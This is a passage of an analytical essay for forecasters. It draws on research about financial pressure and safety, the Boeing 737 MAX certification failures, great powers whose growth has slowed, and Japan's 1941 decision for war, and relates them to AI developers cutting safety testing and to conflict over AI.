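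- Credit markets seized up in 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008 before falling back, which changed the cash available to oil companies' other businesses.

For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw matched the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones, to estimate roughly what would have happened anyway, and compared the changes in injury rates. After the tax holiday, the companies with a windfall had about 0.6 fewer injuries per million hours worked than expected from this comparison, a fall of about 2.4% from the average of 24.7. The windfall was fairly small, and scaling it up to one standard deviation of cash flow gives a fall of 8.7%. The equivalent figures are 11.9% for the credit crisis and 8.4% for oil, although the coefficient they report for the crisis implies a figure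 closer to 9%.

The tax holiday is the most convincing of the three comparisons. The two groups in the credit crisis comparison already had different trends in injury rates before the crisis, and the oil comparison depends on only 19 companies. Still, a shortage of money is the most likely explanation for all three results, because a single hidden cause would have to affect three different sets of companies in the same direction. A forecaster who learns that a company is short of cash should raise its expected injury rate modestly rather than predict a disaster.

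Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery, which investigators blamed partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. Companies generally don't account for safety spending separately, so outsiders can't see the cuts. Inspections may not reveal them either. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt, and Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that firms can save money in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule.

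Customers bear some of the danger too. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher chance of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and severe recalls. Companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls, which again suggests that financial pressure was the cause. Recalls are an imperfect measure because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. But if the indebted companies were the careless ones, this would hide the effect, so it probably does not explain the result.

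Lenders can make safety worse. A company that breaks a condition of its loan, known as a covenant, gives its lenders the power to demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the resulting pressure to cut costs harmed the safety of ordinary employees. Lenders who would stop a failing AI developer from taking risks with their money might therefore also insist on a smaller testing budget.

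### Too much business

Companies can also neglect safety when they are doing well. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied metal mines in the United States, which individually have no control over world metal prices. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially. An hour spent on a safety check costs a mine more in lost output when the ore is worth more. Injuries fell when mines received extra cash without their output becoming more valuable.

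Mines therefore neglected safety when they were short of money or short of time, and in a boom the shortage of time had the larger effect. Another $10 billion from an investor removes an AI developer's shortage of money but not its shortage of time. If a rival is about to release a better model, the developer may lose customers with each week it spends on testing, however much cash it has.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

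Boeing's trouble with the 737 MAX began with competition from Airbus. In 2011 Airbus was selling the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines, and Boeing was in danger of losing an order from American Airlines. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. In November 2011 the Indonesian airline Lion Air ordered 201 MAXs, as part of what was then the largest order in Boeing's history.

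Putting new engines on an old design looks like threat rigidity, since Boeing fell back on something familiar. Airbus had already done the same. Boeing made the more dangerous choices later, as it tried to keep the aircraft cheap, on schedule and easy for existing 737 pilots to fly.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest official account. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. They describe intense financial pressure to compete with the A320neo, which led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, told reporters that senior managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737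 Max plane*. One of the programme's main principles was that pilots should not need simulator training, which would have taken time and cost airlines money.

The new engines were larger and were mounted differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Every 737 MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty reading could trigger it.

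People inside Boeing noticed the danger. An engineer questioned the reliance on a single sensor in 2015. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not report this result to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the rules did not require it to. The FAA relied on selected Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf. One of them raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, but only within the company. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

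On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

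### How much of it was competition

The House committee lists competitive pressure as one of five themes, alongside faulty design assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's managers. The committee does not say how much each contributed, but the evidence ties some decisions to competition more closely than others.

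The link to competition is clearest in pilot training. A 2013 internal email records a plan to describe MCAS as part of the speed trim function, to avoid stricter certification and any effect on training. The employee representing the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing wanted to sell an aircraft that 737 pilots could fly without simulator time, and a prominent new system would have put that at risk. Competition therefore explains some of the concealment as well as the cost-cutting.

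It explains MCAS's reliance on a single sensor less well. The aircraft already carried a second one, and Boeing later planned to use both. Boeing's engineers also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction in time, and did not classify MCAS as critical to safety. After changing its design in 2016, they did not repeat their analysis of how it might fail. They might have skipped that step because they were in a hurry, or because they wrongly believed that the system was harmless.

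The FAA's failures had older causes. Its managers had overruled their own specialists on other Boeing designs, and the committee blames regulatory capture, meaning the regulator had come to serve the industry it oversaw. The committee's publications do not quite agree on whether Boeing broke the rules. Its fact sheet for a reform bill, the *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act* (2020), says the single-sensor design violated an FAA requirement. The longer report describes a draft FAA review from February 2019 that found no violations, and takes two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the system was flawed. If the draft review was right, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have prevented the crashes.

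A forecaster in 2011 could have predicted that Boeing would press its engineers to hold down costs, meet the schedule and limit pilot training, since an aircraft that arrived late or needed expensive training would have been harder to sell, but nobody could have predicted MCAS from that alone. By 2016 some people inside Boeing knew enough to expect trouble, but outsiders did not. The case is famous because it ended in disaster. Many other companies have rushed a product to match a competitor without causing any deaths, and no committee has investigated them. The 737 MAX therefore shows how competition can damage safety, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

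### Restraints on airlines and on AI developers

Rose names several groups with a reason to punish an unsafe airline. Passengers may pay less, employees may demand higher wages, and insurers may raise their premiums. Investors seem to respond as well. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was about 6.1% lower when its injury rate had been one standard deviation higher the year before, although bad management could explain both. These groups can only respond to dangers they know about, and Rose points out that an airline may know more about its own safety than they do.

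Regulators can demand information that customers cannot. The FAA could do this, and could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it depended on Boeing's employees to tell it which risks to examine. AI developers in the United States don't need a comparable certificate before releasing a general-purpose model. If Congress required one, and the certifying agency relied on developers' own tests and staff, the agency could easily repeat the FAA's mistake.

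Insurers can't estimate risk as reliably in AI as in aviation. An airline makes similar flights year after year, so an insurer can estimate its accident rate and set its premium accordingly. A new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and a short record of harm is weak evidence of how bad its worst failure could be. An insurer would also have to find out that a developer had shortened its testing before raising the developer's premium.

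Accidents eventually forced Boeing to change. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reports billions of dollars in losses and the grounding of the company's best-selling jet. Boeing then agreed to connect both sensors, prevent repeated activation and recommend simulator training. The prospect of such losses had not been enough to make Boeing change beforehand, and even the first crash did not stop the flights. According to prospect theory, people give small chances of disaster too much weight, which should have made Boeing more careful, but they have to consider the chance first. Boeing judged one combination of sensor failures so improbable that it did not analyse it, even though it had called a slow response by the pilots in that situation potentially catastrophic.

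A plane crash has a known date and death toll, and investigators can examine the wreckage. Some AI failures would be just as obvious, such as a system shutting down a hospital's computers. Others would be harder to trace, such as a model giving slightly worse medical advice to millions of people or helping a criminal who could have found the same help elsewhere. A developer would have less to fear from cutting its tests if the resulting failures were hard to trace.

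Employees may notice problems sooner. Boeing's engineers raised the right concerns almost three years before the first crash, and whistleblowers later helped the committee's investigation. Engineers at AI developers see test results first and could warn outsiders while a release can still be stopped, if they have someone to tell and can afford to lose their jobs.

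## Great powers whose growth slowed

When a great power's economy slows, its government can raise tariffs, jail its opponents or invade a neighbour, and only its own people or other states can stop it. No regulator has authority over it, as one does over an insolvent bank or an unsafe aircraft. Political scientists disagree about what such governments usually do. Some find that they expand abroad, and others find that they cut their commitments.

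### Beckley's peaking powers

In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, the political scientist Beckley (2023) asks why a rising power that profits from the world as it is would risk those profits by attacking anyone. His answer is that its growth has slowed. He uses the term "peaking power" for a rising state whose boom has slowed but not yet stopped, and argues that such states have been the most dangerous kind of country over the past 150 years.

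An earlier essay by Beckley, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, counts a great power as a case if its economy grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade or more and its average growth rate then fell by at least half over another decade. A country that slowed from 8% to 4% would qualify, even though 4% is fast for a rich country. Nearly a dozen cases qualify, and the essay names eight: the United States and Imperial Russia in the late nineteenth century, Japan and Germany between the world wars, the Soviet Union, France and Japan from the 1970s, and Russia after 2009. According to Beckley, none of them quietly accepted slower growth.

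One response he looks for is repression at home, such as breaking strikes, jailing dissidents or imposing martial law. The other is mercantilist expansion abroad, in which a government uses its power to secure markets and raw materials for its own firms. It may use tariffs, loans, foreign investment, a navy to guard trade routes, or an army of occupation.

A long boom makes leaders more ambitious, raises citizens' expectations, and alarms other states. When growth slows, leaders fear unrest at home and rivals who might take advantage. Reform could restore growth, but it takes years and threatens the people who keep the regime in power. Expansion seems to offer new wealth, popular support and protection from rivals without reform. Because leaders expect this opportunity to pass, they turn to aggression while the country is still strong.

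In *The Dangers of Peak China*, Beckley (2023) contrasts a great power whose growth has slowed with one that is still booming, which can wait, and one in decline, which often has to cut back to stay solvent. Ref and colleagues proposed a similar pattern for companies, in which they take the most risk at a moderate shortfall, but Beckley's argument doesn't depend on a taste for risk.

Researchers have tested something close to one of these steps, the fear that trouble at home will embolden rivals. *War Effort* (Lewis 2023) summarises work by Rachel Myrick and Chen Wang, who ran a survey experiment in China and examined how rival governments behaved after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They found no robust evidence that American polarisation made rivals more assertive. This weakens Beckley's argument only slightly, because polarisation differs from an economic slowdown and leaders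 may fear an attack that never comes.

Beckley says two main conditions affect how violent the expansion becomes. One is the openness of the world economy. Japan took resources by force in the 1930s, when foreign markets were closing, but could trade and invest abroad peacefully in the 1970s. The other is the state's role in its own economy. Where the government and large firms depend on each other, leaders will protect those firms and help them find markets abroad, and an autocrat can make the rest of the population pay for it. Beckley identifies five state-dominated economies that slowed while foreign markets were closing, all of which turned to military coercion and conquest: Imperial Russia, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia.

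All five cases fit the pattern, but they are far from independent tests of it, because three are Russian or Soviet governments and the other two faced the same world economy between the wars.

The claim that every peaking power expanded is also weaker than it sounds, because Beckley defines expansion so broadly. He counts Germany's conquests, but also the activities of France and Japan. France stationed 14,000 troops in its former African colonies and intervened a dozen times over two decades. Japan bought stakes in foreign mines, technology firms and real estate, acquired advanced ships and aircraft, and patrolled sea lanes up to 1,000 miles from its coast. Nearly all great powers, peaking or not, would meet this definition over a decade or two.

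### Russia and the United States around 1900

During its economic boom, Imperial Russia followed a policy of "peaceful penetration" in the Far East, using trade and investment to gain influence. As growth slowed around the turn of the century, it occupied parts of Korea and Manchuria with 170,000 troops to secure markets, raw materials and ice-free ports. Beckley adds that the navy's budget rose by 40% between 1901 and 1905, and that by 1905 about 70% of the empire was under martial law. The expansion ended when Japan defeated Russia that year.

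The dates weaken some of this evidence. The war with Japan began in February 1904, so the naval figure includes wartime spending. Martial law spread in 1905 during a revolution that the war had helped to provoke. Both were partly results of the expansion, so we can't treat them as separate responses to the slowdown. Beckley also lists the Trans-Siberian railway, which Russia began in 1891, while its economy was growing fast. Russia abandoned peaceful penetration at about the right time for his argument, but it sent troops into Manchuria during the Boxer uprising of 1900. The uprising threatened Russia's railway there, which gave it another reason to act.

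The United States expanded after a series of depressions that began in the 1880s. It adopted the highest tariffs in the world, suppressed strikes, built a large navy, and pushed exports and investment into Latin America and East Asia. It then fought Spain, took Puerto Rico and the Philippines, and sent troops to China.

Which party held power made a difference. Beckley notes that Republicans favoured this policy, while Democrats opposed it and cut tariffs and naval construction when in office. The worst depression of the period began in 1893. That year Grover Cleveland, a Democrat, returned to the presidency and withdrew a treaty to annex Hawaii. The United States annexed Hawaii and fought Spain in 1898, under the Republican William McKinley, when the economy was already recovering. A forecaster in 1893 would have needed to predict the result of the next presidential election as well as the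 growth rate.

CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, instead attributes the same expansion to economic momentum, in a country that had settled its western frontier, had a booming steel industry, and was looking overseas for markets. To choose between the two accounts, we would need to know how often great powers expand when their growth is not slowing. A list of only powers that slowed cannot show that slowing made expansion more likely. Britain, for example, was a rising power when it fought the Opium Wars against China, as Beckley noted in an interview with Tufts Now (2026), his university's news site. Beckley's better evidence is that some countries that slowed, such as Russia, became more aggressive than they had been during their own booms.

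### Powers that lost their rank

Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) reached a more reassuring conclusion after comparing 18 cases of acute relative decline among great powers since 1870. In most cases, the declining power retrenched, which they define as an "intentional reduction in the overall cost of a state's foreign policy" (quoted in Parham 2024). Retrenchment often worked, and the states that retrenched did markedly better than those that chose other policies. Declining states generally shifted burdens to allies, cut military spending and personnel, and avoided military disputes, according to the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*.

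States that retrenched may owe part of their success to the conditions that made retrenchment possible. A state with a reliable ally can safely hand over a distant base, and the same ally may help it recover. A state surrounded by enemies might do badly whether or not it retrenched.

The two researchers later expanded the argument into a book. According to an extract on the political blog Hot Air, *Managing American decline* (2018), the book covers 16 cases, and most of the states retrenched promptly and in proportion to their decline. They argue that states do this to stay solvent, because a bankrupt state may lose its independence.

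MacDonald and Parent's findings conflict with Beckley's largely because they studied different states. Beckley selects states whose growth fell by half, while MacDonald and Parent select states that fell in the ranking of great powers by economic output.

Suppose country A has an economy of 100 and grows at 8% a year, while country B has an economy of 150 and grows at 2%. A would overtake B in about seven years, or in about 21 if A's growth fell to 4%. That slowdown would make A a peaking power by Beckley's rule, even though it would still be catching up. B can't be a peaking power because it has never had a boom, but it would enter MacDonald and Parent's list when A overtook it. Both theories would be right if A built a navy while B brought its troops home.

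The two sides also measure different outcomes. MacDonald and Parent ask whether the total cost of foreign policy fell, while Beckley asks whether the state tried to extend its reach. A government that closed foreign bases while lending heavily to secure oil and minerals might count as retrenching in one study and expanding in the other. States that refuse to retrench also do not necessarily attack. *Grand Strategies of Declining Powers* (MacDonald and Parent, 2021) lists expansion, bluffing, binding and appeasement as alternatives to retrenchment.

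MacDonald and Parent explain the extent of retrenchment by how fast a state declines, and think other scholars have exaggerated the power of interest groups and bureaucracies to prevent it. Beckley, by contrast, thinks that state-owned firms and armed forces that profit from expansion make expansion hard to reverse. If Beckley is right, a forecaster should study who receives those profits, whereas the growth figures of the state and its rivals matter more if MacDonald and Parent are right.

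According to a review in *The Atlantic*, MacDonald and Parent's *Twilight of the Titans* also makes a strong case that preventive war is self-defeating for a declining power. A state that attacks now because it expects to be weaker later uses up resources that could have helped it recover. Leaders can still make that mistake, as Japan's did in 1941.

### Wars to distract the public

Leaders may also start a conflict, known as a diversionary war, to distract people from trouble at home. Beckley similarly argues that expansion can rally the nation around its rulers. But a diversionary war could happen in any country with an unpopular government, including one whose economy has never boomed.

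Researchers usually test the theory by checking whether governments use force more often when a measure of domestic trouble is high. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, describes two decades of such tests as producing mixed and often contradictory results. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, points out that scholars such as Stoll (1984) and James and Hristoulas (1994) concentrated on leaders who might lose elections, usually in the United States, and paid much less attention to autocracies. This gap matters because Beckley expects the most aggression from autocracies.

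The results may be mixed partly because using force abroad to distract the public is only one of several options. Most research looks for a direct link between unrest and force, as Oakes (2006) observes in *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*. A troubled government might instead repress its opponents or offer reforms. It might also turn on a minority at home, although support for that idea is also mixed, according to *Domestic diversion and strategic behavior by minority groups*.

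Suppose 10% of calm governments use force in a given period, and domestic trouble raises that to 15%. A study of 100 calm governments and 100 troubled ones could easily miss the difference, or find the opposite, by chance. We should therefore expect mixed results whether the effect is small or doesn't exist.

Fravel looked for diversion in two cases where it should be easy to find, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. He found little support for the theory in either. This gives us less reason to trust it elsewhere, although two cases can't rule out a modest general tendency.

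Argentina's seizure of the Falklands is the most important case because it is the standard example of a government starting a war to distract the public from problems at home. Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2021) examined recently declassified documents and found that they cast further doubt on this explanation. They think long-term changes in power and the psychological biases of the junta's members explain the decision better. Some evidence does suggest a distraction. The military government was unpopular, and although Argentina had long claimed the islands, it could have waited for the military cuts that Britain had openly announced for later that year.

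Oakes concludes in *Diversionary War* that starting a conflict abroad is at best an ineffectual way for leaders to manage unrest at home. A forecaster who sees protests in a country with a slowing economy should raise the estimated chance of an attack only slightly, and put at least as much effort into forecasting repression and reform.

### The forecast for China

Beckley's main concern is China. By his figures, its growth fell from 15% in 2007 to 6% in 2019, and many economists think the true rate was about half the official one. Over the same period China tightened censorship and surveillance, tripled its investment abroad and quintupled its overseas lending. It also built warships rapidly and rammed or intercepted other countries' ships and aircraft more often. China is a state-led autocracy facing rising protectionism, so it meets both of Beckley's conditions for a violent response.

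He forecast that slower growth would make China more repressive and aggressive, and that its competition with the United States would be sharpest in the 2020s. The gravest danger he named was a Chinese attempt to conquer Taiwan. He also expected China to seek control of goods that other countries can't do without, and listed AI and semiconductors among the industries it was trying to dominate. He thought economic problems might force China to reduce its ambitions by the 2030s.

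This forecast is more specific than many because it gives a decade and a target. But Beckley gave no probability of an invasion. If none happens by 2030, he could say that China expanded in other ways, or that the United States deterred it. In 2022 he reported that Pentagon commanders feared an assault by the middle of the decade. In April 2026 he still described a Chinese attack as something he feared might happen. That weakens the most urgent version of the warning, but is little evidence about the rest of the decade.

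Some critics doubt that China's leaders think their country has peaked. The Asia Society's *The Delusion of Peak China* argues that Xi Jinping still believes China is rising, and acts accordingly. If so, that would undermine Beckley's explanation, because a leader who expects to be stronger in ten years has no reason to hurry. Beckley points to internal speeches in which Xi warned party members of a Soviet-style collapse, and to a ban on negative economic news. But Xi might be confident himself and warn of collapse to keep officials disciplined.

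As with companies, whether a country seems to be in decline depends on the measure used. The China Leadership Monitor reports that China's economy fell from 75% of the size of America's in 2021 to 65% at the end of 2023. A weaker Chinese currency caused part of that fall. Measured by purchasing power, which adjusts for local prices, China's economy was already larger than America's. Chinese leaders could therefore conclude either that they had limited time to act or that China was still rising.

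Other critics accept the slowdown but question what follows from it. A review in Responsible Statecraft (2022) welcomed the attention to a peaking China but disputed the comparison with the years before 1914 and 1941. Erik Gartzke, a political scientist, draws the opposite conclusion from Beckley's, arguing that if China falls behind economically, it will not overtake the United States, which removes one classic cause of war. Drezner, in *The Rising Dangers of a Falling China*, thinks both can be right, since a slowdown may reduce the danger of a war over who leads while increasing the danger from leaders who expect worse to come. In an earlier review, Drezner had asked how the peaking-power theory's predictions differ from those of rival theories. This remains a problem, because China could build the same warships out of confidence or desperation. A return to fast growth would help to tell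 these motives apart, since Beckley's theory implies that China would then become more patient, while a theory based on growing confidence implies that it would press harder.

Beckley has since widened his argument, telling Tufts Now in 2026 that no country is rising as Britain, Germany or Japan once did, because populations are ageing and established powers make it hard for newcomers to catch up. He sees some hope in this, since older and more indebted societies may be less willing to support wars abroad. He still regards China as a massive threat, although he doubts it could turn its economic size into usable power in a major crisis.

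If ageing restrains governments, the earlier peaking powers are a poor guide to China, because they were mostly younger societies. In the same interview, Beckley said that some declining powers "strike while they still can", and gave Russia as an example. In 2023 he had distinguished declining powers, which often have to retrench, from peaking powers, which he considered more dangerous. A forecaster using the theory has to classify a country as peaking or declining before it acts, and the distinction seems to be getting less clear.

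### A base rate from very few cases

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. The table gives estimates of several base rates, with "nearly a dozen" taken as 11. Imperial Russia, Japan and Germany count as having fought a major war with another great power, and the three unnamed cases are assumed not to have. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced the count.

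| Cases | Outcome | Count | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaking powers | Expansion of any kind | 11 of 11 | 100% | 72–100% |
| State-led peaking powers facing closing markets | Military coercion and conquest | 5 of 5 | 100% | 48–100% |
| Peaking powers | Major war with another great power | 3 of 11 | 27% | 6–61% |
| Powers that lost rank | Retrenchment | At least 10 of 18 | At least 56% | 31–78% if exactly 10 |

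A reasonable starting estimate of a peaking power's risk of a major war is 27% over ten years, or about 3% a year if spread evenly. The plausible range runs from unlikely to more likely than not, and even that is too narrow because it treats the cases as independent, though Japan and Germany fought in the same world war. None of the four named peaking powers from after 1945 fought a major war, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, but with only four cases the true rate could still be as high as 60%.

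The estimate also depends on which list of cases is used. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* pairs rising powers with the ruling powers they challenged, beginning with fifteenth-century Portugal and Spain, which avoided war. China could belong on that list as a challenger and on Beckley's as a slowing power. MacDonald and Parent's rule would exclude it because it has lost ground to the United States but kept its place in the ranking.

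These base rates are even less useful for forecasting a government's technology policy, because they cover wars, occupations and military budgets. Beckley's cases give some reason to expect a state-led power whose growth is slowing to put more money into industries it considers strategic, but they contain almost nothing about whether it would regulate those industries more or less strictly.

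## Japan in 1941, and whether a state losing an AI race would attack

Japan is especially useful to forecasters among the peaking powers that fought a major war, because records survive of the conferences at which its leaders weighed their chances. In 1941 they chose to attack the United States, which had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, although several of them doubted that Japan could win a long war. Some writers on AI strategy expect a government that is losing a race for advanced AI to use force too, so it matters which features of Japan's position led to the attack.

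### From China to the freeze

Japan annexed Korea in 1910, seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded China in 1937. By the end of 1941 the war in China had killed 180,000 Japanese soldiers, with no victory in sight. The fighting also made Japan more dependent on American fuel. Japan imported about 90% of its oil, and at least three-quarters of those imports came from the United States, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009).

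The United States began to use this dependence in 1940. It withdrew from a trade treaty in January, banned sales of aviation fuel in July, and stopped exports of scrap iron in September. By early 1941 it had added steel, copper and nickel, but it still sold Japan ordinary oil. Japan's leaders feared oil would be next. On 2 July 1941, ministers and military chiefs met before the emperor at an Imperial Conference and approved the occupation of southern French Indochina, which was within reach of the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. They accepted that this might lead to war with Britain and the United States.

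President Franklin Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. He meant to release some of the money for oil so that he could adjust the pressure on Japan. But Japanese buyers needed permits from the State Department and the Treasury, where officials who wanted harsher sanctions, including Dean Acheson, refused every application. When Roosevelt discovered in August that oil sales had stopped, he let the decision stand, for reasons that remain unclear. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and together the measures cut Japan's foreign trade by between half and three-quarters.

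Japan decided to move south before the oil embargo, which Roosevelt's government imposed in response. The embargo mainly gave Japan's leaders a deadline, though people often describe it as the cause of the war.

### The autumn conferences

Japan had stockpiled enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, or less if it fought a major campaign. On 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the national planning board, told an Imperial Conference that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. Two months later Prime Minister Hideki Tojo said the armed forces would have no petroleum in two years. The two estimates differ by more than a year, but both meant that the navy would eventually be unable to sail.

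The navy also expected to fall further behind in ships. In late 1941 it had 70% of the US Navy's tonnage, and the Japanese expected this to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944, based on the two countries' building programmes. At the September conference the navy and army chiefs of staff, Osami Nagano and Hajime Sugiyama, conceded that a war would probably be long, but argued for starting it soon because Japan was growing weaker relative to the United States.

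Officials prepared written answers for that conference, including one on how the war would end. They thought an American surrender almost impossible but hoped that early victories, or Germany's defeat of Britain, would turn American opinion against the war. On 1 November ministers and military chiefs agreed to attack in early December unless diplomacy succeeded by the end of November. An Imperial Conference confirmed the deadline four days later, along with negotiating terms that Roosevelt could not accept, such as a free hand in China.

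Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet and championed the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the previous prime minister that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", but had no confidence beyond that. About two months before the attack, he still advised against a war with so little chance of success. The army had never assessed the United States as an enemy and treated a Pacific war as the navy's business. It saw no reason to object unless the navy said outright that it could not win, and the navy's leaders did not say so. Nobody who shared Yamamoto's doubts was going to stop the plan, so a forecaster who had heard the admirals' private doubts might have wrongly expected Japan to hold back.

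### What American officials expected

Acheson thought that "no rational Japanese could believe" an attack would bring anything but disaster. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, also expected Japan to be sensible enough not to attack. They were right about how a war would go for Japan, but they neglected what it faced if it stayed out of one. The United States was demanding that Japan leave China and Indochina, and Japan would run out of oil if it refused. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, describes the discussions in Tokyo as a long and agonised debate between two repugnant alternatives.

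Other Americans made better forecasts. Roosevelt said in October 1940 that cutting off oil would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, warned in early November 1941 that Japan might risk national suicide rather than give way. Americans therefore knew enough to foresee the general direction of Japan's response.

Japan's target was much harder to foresee. Roosevelt worried that Japan would attack only British and Dutch colonies, which would leave him struggling to persuade Congress to fight. The US army and navy believed Pearl Harbor was impregnable. Roosevelt had kept the fleet there to deter Japan, but Yamamoto observed that keeping it close enough to threaten Japan also put it within Japan's reach.

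Lehmann (2009) argues that the oil embargo was deliberate and grew out of an American policy that began soon after the First World War. If so, the embargo is a less clear example of a failed forecast, because some officials may have wanted to weaken Japan whether or not it backed down.

### The logic of preventive attack

A leader who expects to be weaker later still has no reason to attack if a settlement reached now will last. Japan's leaders thought a settlement with the United States would not last. The war and navy ministries told the emperor that if Japan made concessions, the United States would grow stronger and demand more. They had some reason to fear this, because when Japan's ambassador in Washington proposed returning to the situation before July in late 1941, the heads of the American army and navy supported the idea to gain time to strengthen their defences in the Pacific.

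Suppose a state values its empire at 100. If it fights now, it has a 30% chance of keeping everything and a 70% chance of losing everything, and the war does it 10 worth of damage whether it wins or loses. Fighting now is therefore worth 20 on average. In three years its chance of winning will be only 10%, and fighting will be worth nothing. Its rival offers a settlement that leaves it with 40, which it would accept if the rival were bound to honour it.

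But in three years the state would be too weak for war to be worthwhile, so the rival could break the settlement and leave the state with 5. If the state sees only a 20% chance that the rival will keep its word, the settlement is worth 12 (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5). The state does better to fight now, although it will probably lose.

The state would accept the settlement if it thought the rival was more than about 43% likely to keep its word. It would also accept if its chance of winning a war now were 20%, or if its losses from fighting were 20, because war would then be worth only 10. The calculation assumes the state has no taste for risk. Under prospect theory, war would be more tempting if the state regarded anything less than its whole empire as a loss.

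Japan's leaders also had other reasons to fight. Nagano argued that surrender would ruin the nation spiritually as well as physically, so it was better to fight even if Japan lost. Record concludes that pride and the threat of economic destruction together determined the decision. Leaders who value resistance for its own sake will accept worse odds than the example implies, and outsiders will find it hard to estimate how much worse.

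Japan's leaders also based the attack on a forecast. Many of them believed that war with the United States was inevitable, and that the United States would fight if Japan seized British and Dutch territory. That was uncertain, since the House of Representatives had extended conscription by only one vote in August 1941. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody could learn whether Congress would otherwise have stayed out of the war.

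### Expectations of trade

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Liberal theorists think it does, because war would interrupt trade. Realists think that dependence on trade makes a state vulnerable, and that it may therefore seize the resources and markets it needs. Considerable evidence supports each side, according to the review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*.

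The political scientist Dale Copeland tries to reconcile them in his book *Economic Interdependence and War*. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, he adds a state's expectations about future trade and investment. Trade encourages peace if the state expects it to continue, but can lead to war if the state expects to lose it. If two countries each import 90% of their oil, the one that expects its supplier to cut it off next year would have much less to lose from a war. In the numerical example, that expectation would reduce the value of a settlement.

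Copeland's argument fits Japan well, and it helps explain a puzzle from *Growth, Import Dependence and War*. Theories of this kind of war usually predict that a leading country will attack a follower that is catching up, but in 1941 the follower attacked. In the paper's mathematical model, a follower may strike first if it depends on strategic imports and could face a blockade.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that arguments like Copeland's do not explain how expectations arise from objective features of the international system. This makes such arguments hard to use for forecasting. Historians can usually find evidence after a war breaks out that leaders expected trade to end, but a forecaster needs signs that are visible beforehand, such as a growing list of sanctions or a rush to stockpile. Both were visible in Japan's case, but many countries face sanctions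 or stockpile oil without attacking anyone. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, applies his theory to China and Russia. American export controls on AI chips give China a reason to expect less trade in at least one strategic good.

### The Chinese bomb

In the early 1960s the United States feared that China would soon have nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or sending covert paramilitary teams to destroy them, and his aides discussed preventive action with Taiwanese officials. This account comes from the National Security Archive's (2001) summary of *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000). In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser said Cuba and the Chinese programme were the two issues foremost in the minds of the highest authority.

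Kennedy also told his envoy Averell Harriman to raise the subject with the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a joint military strike in mind. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

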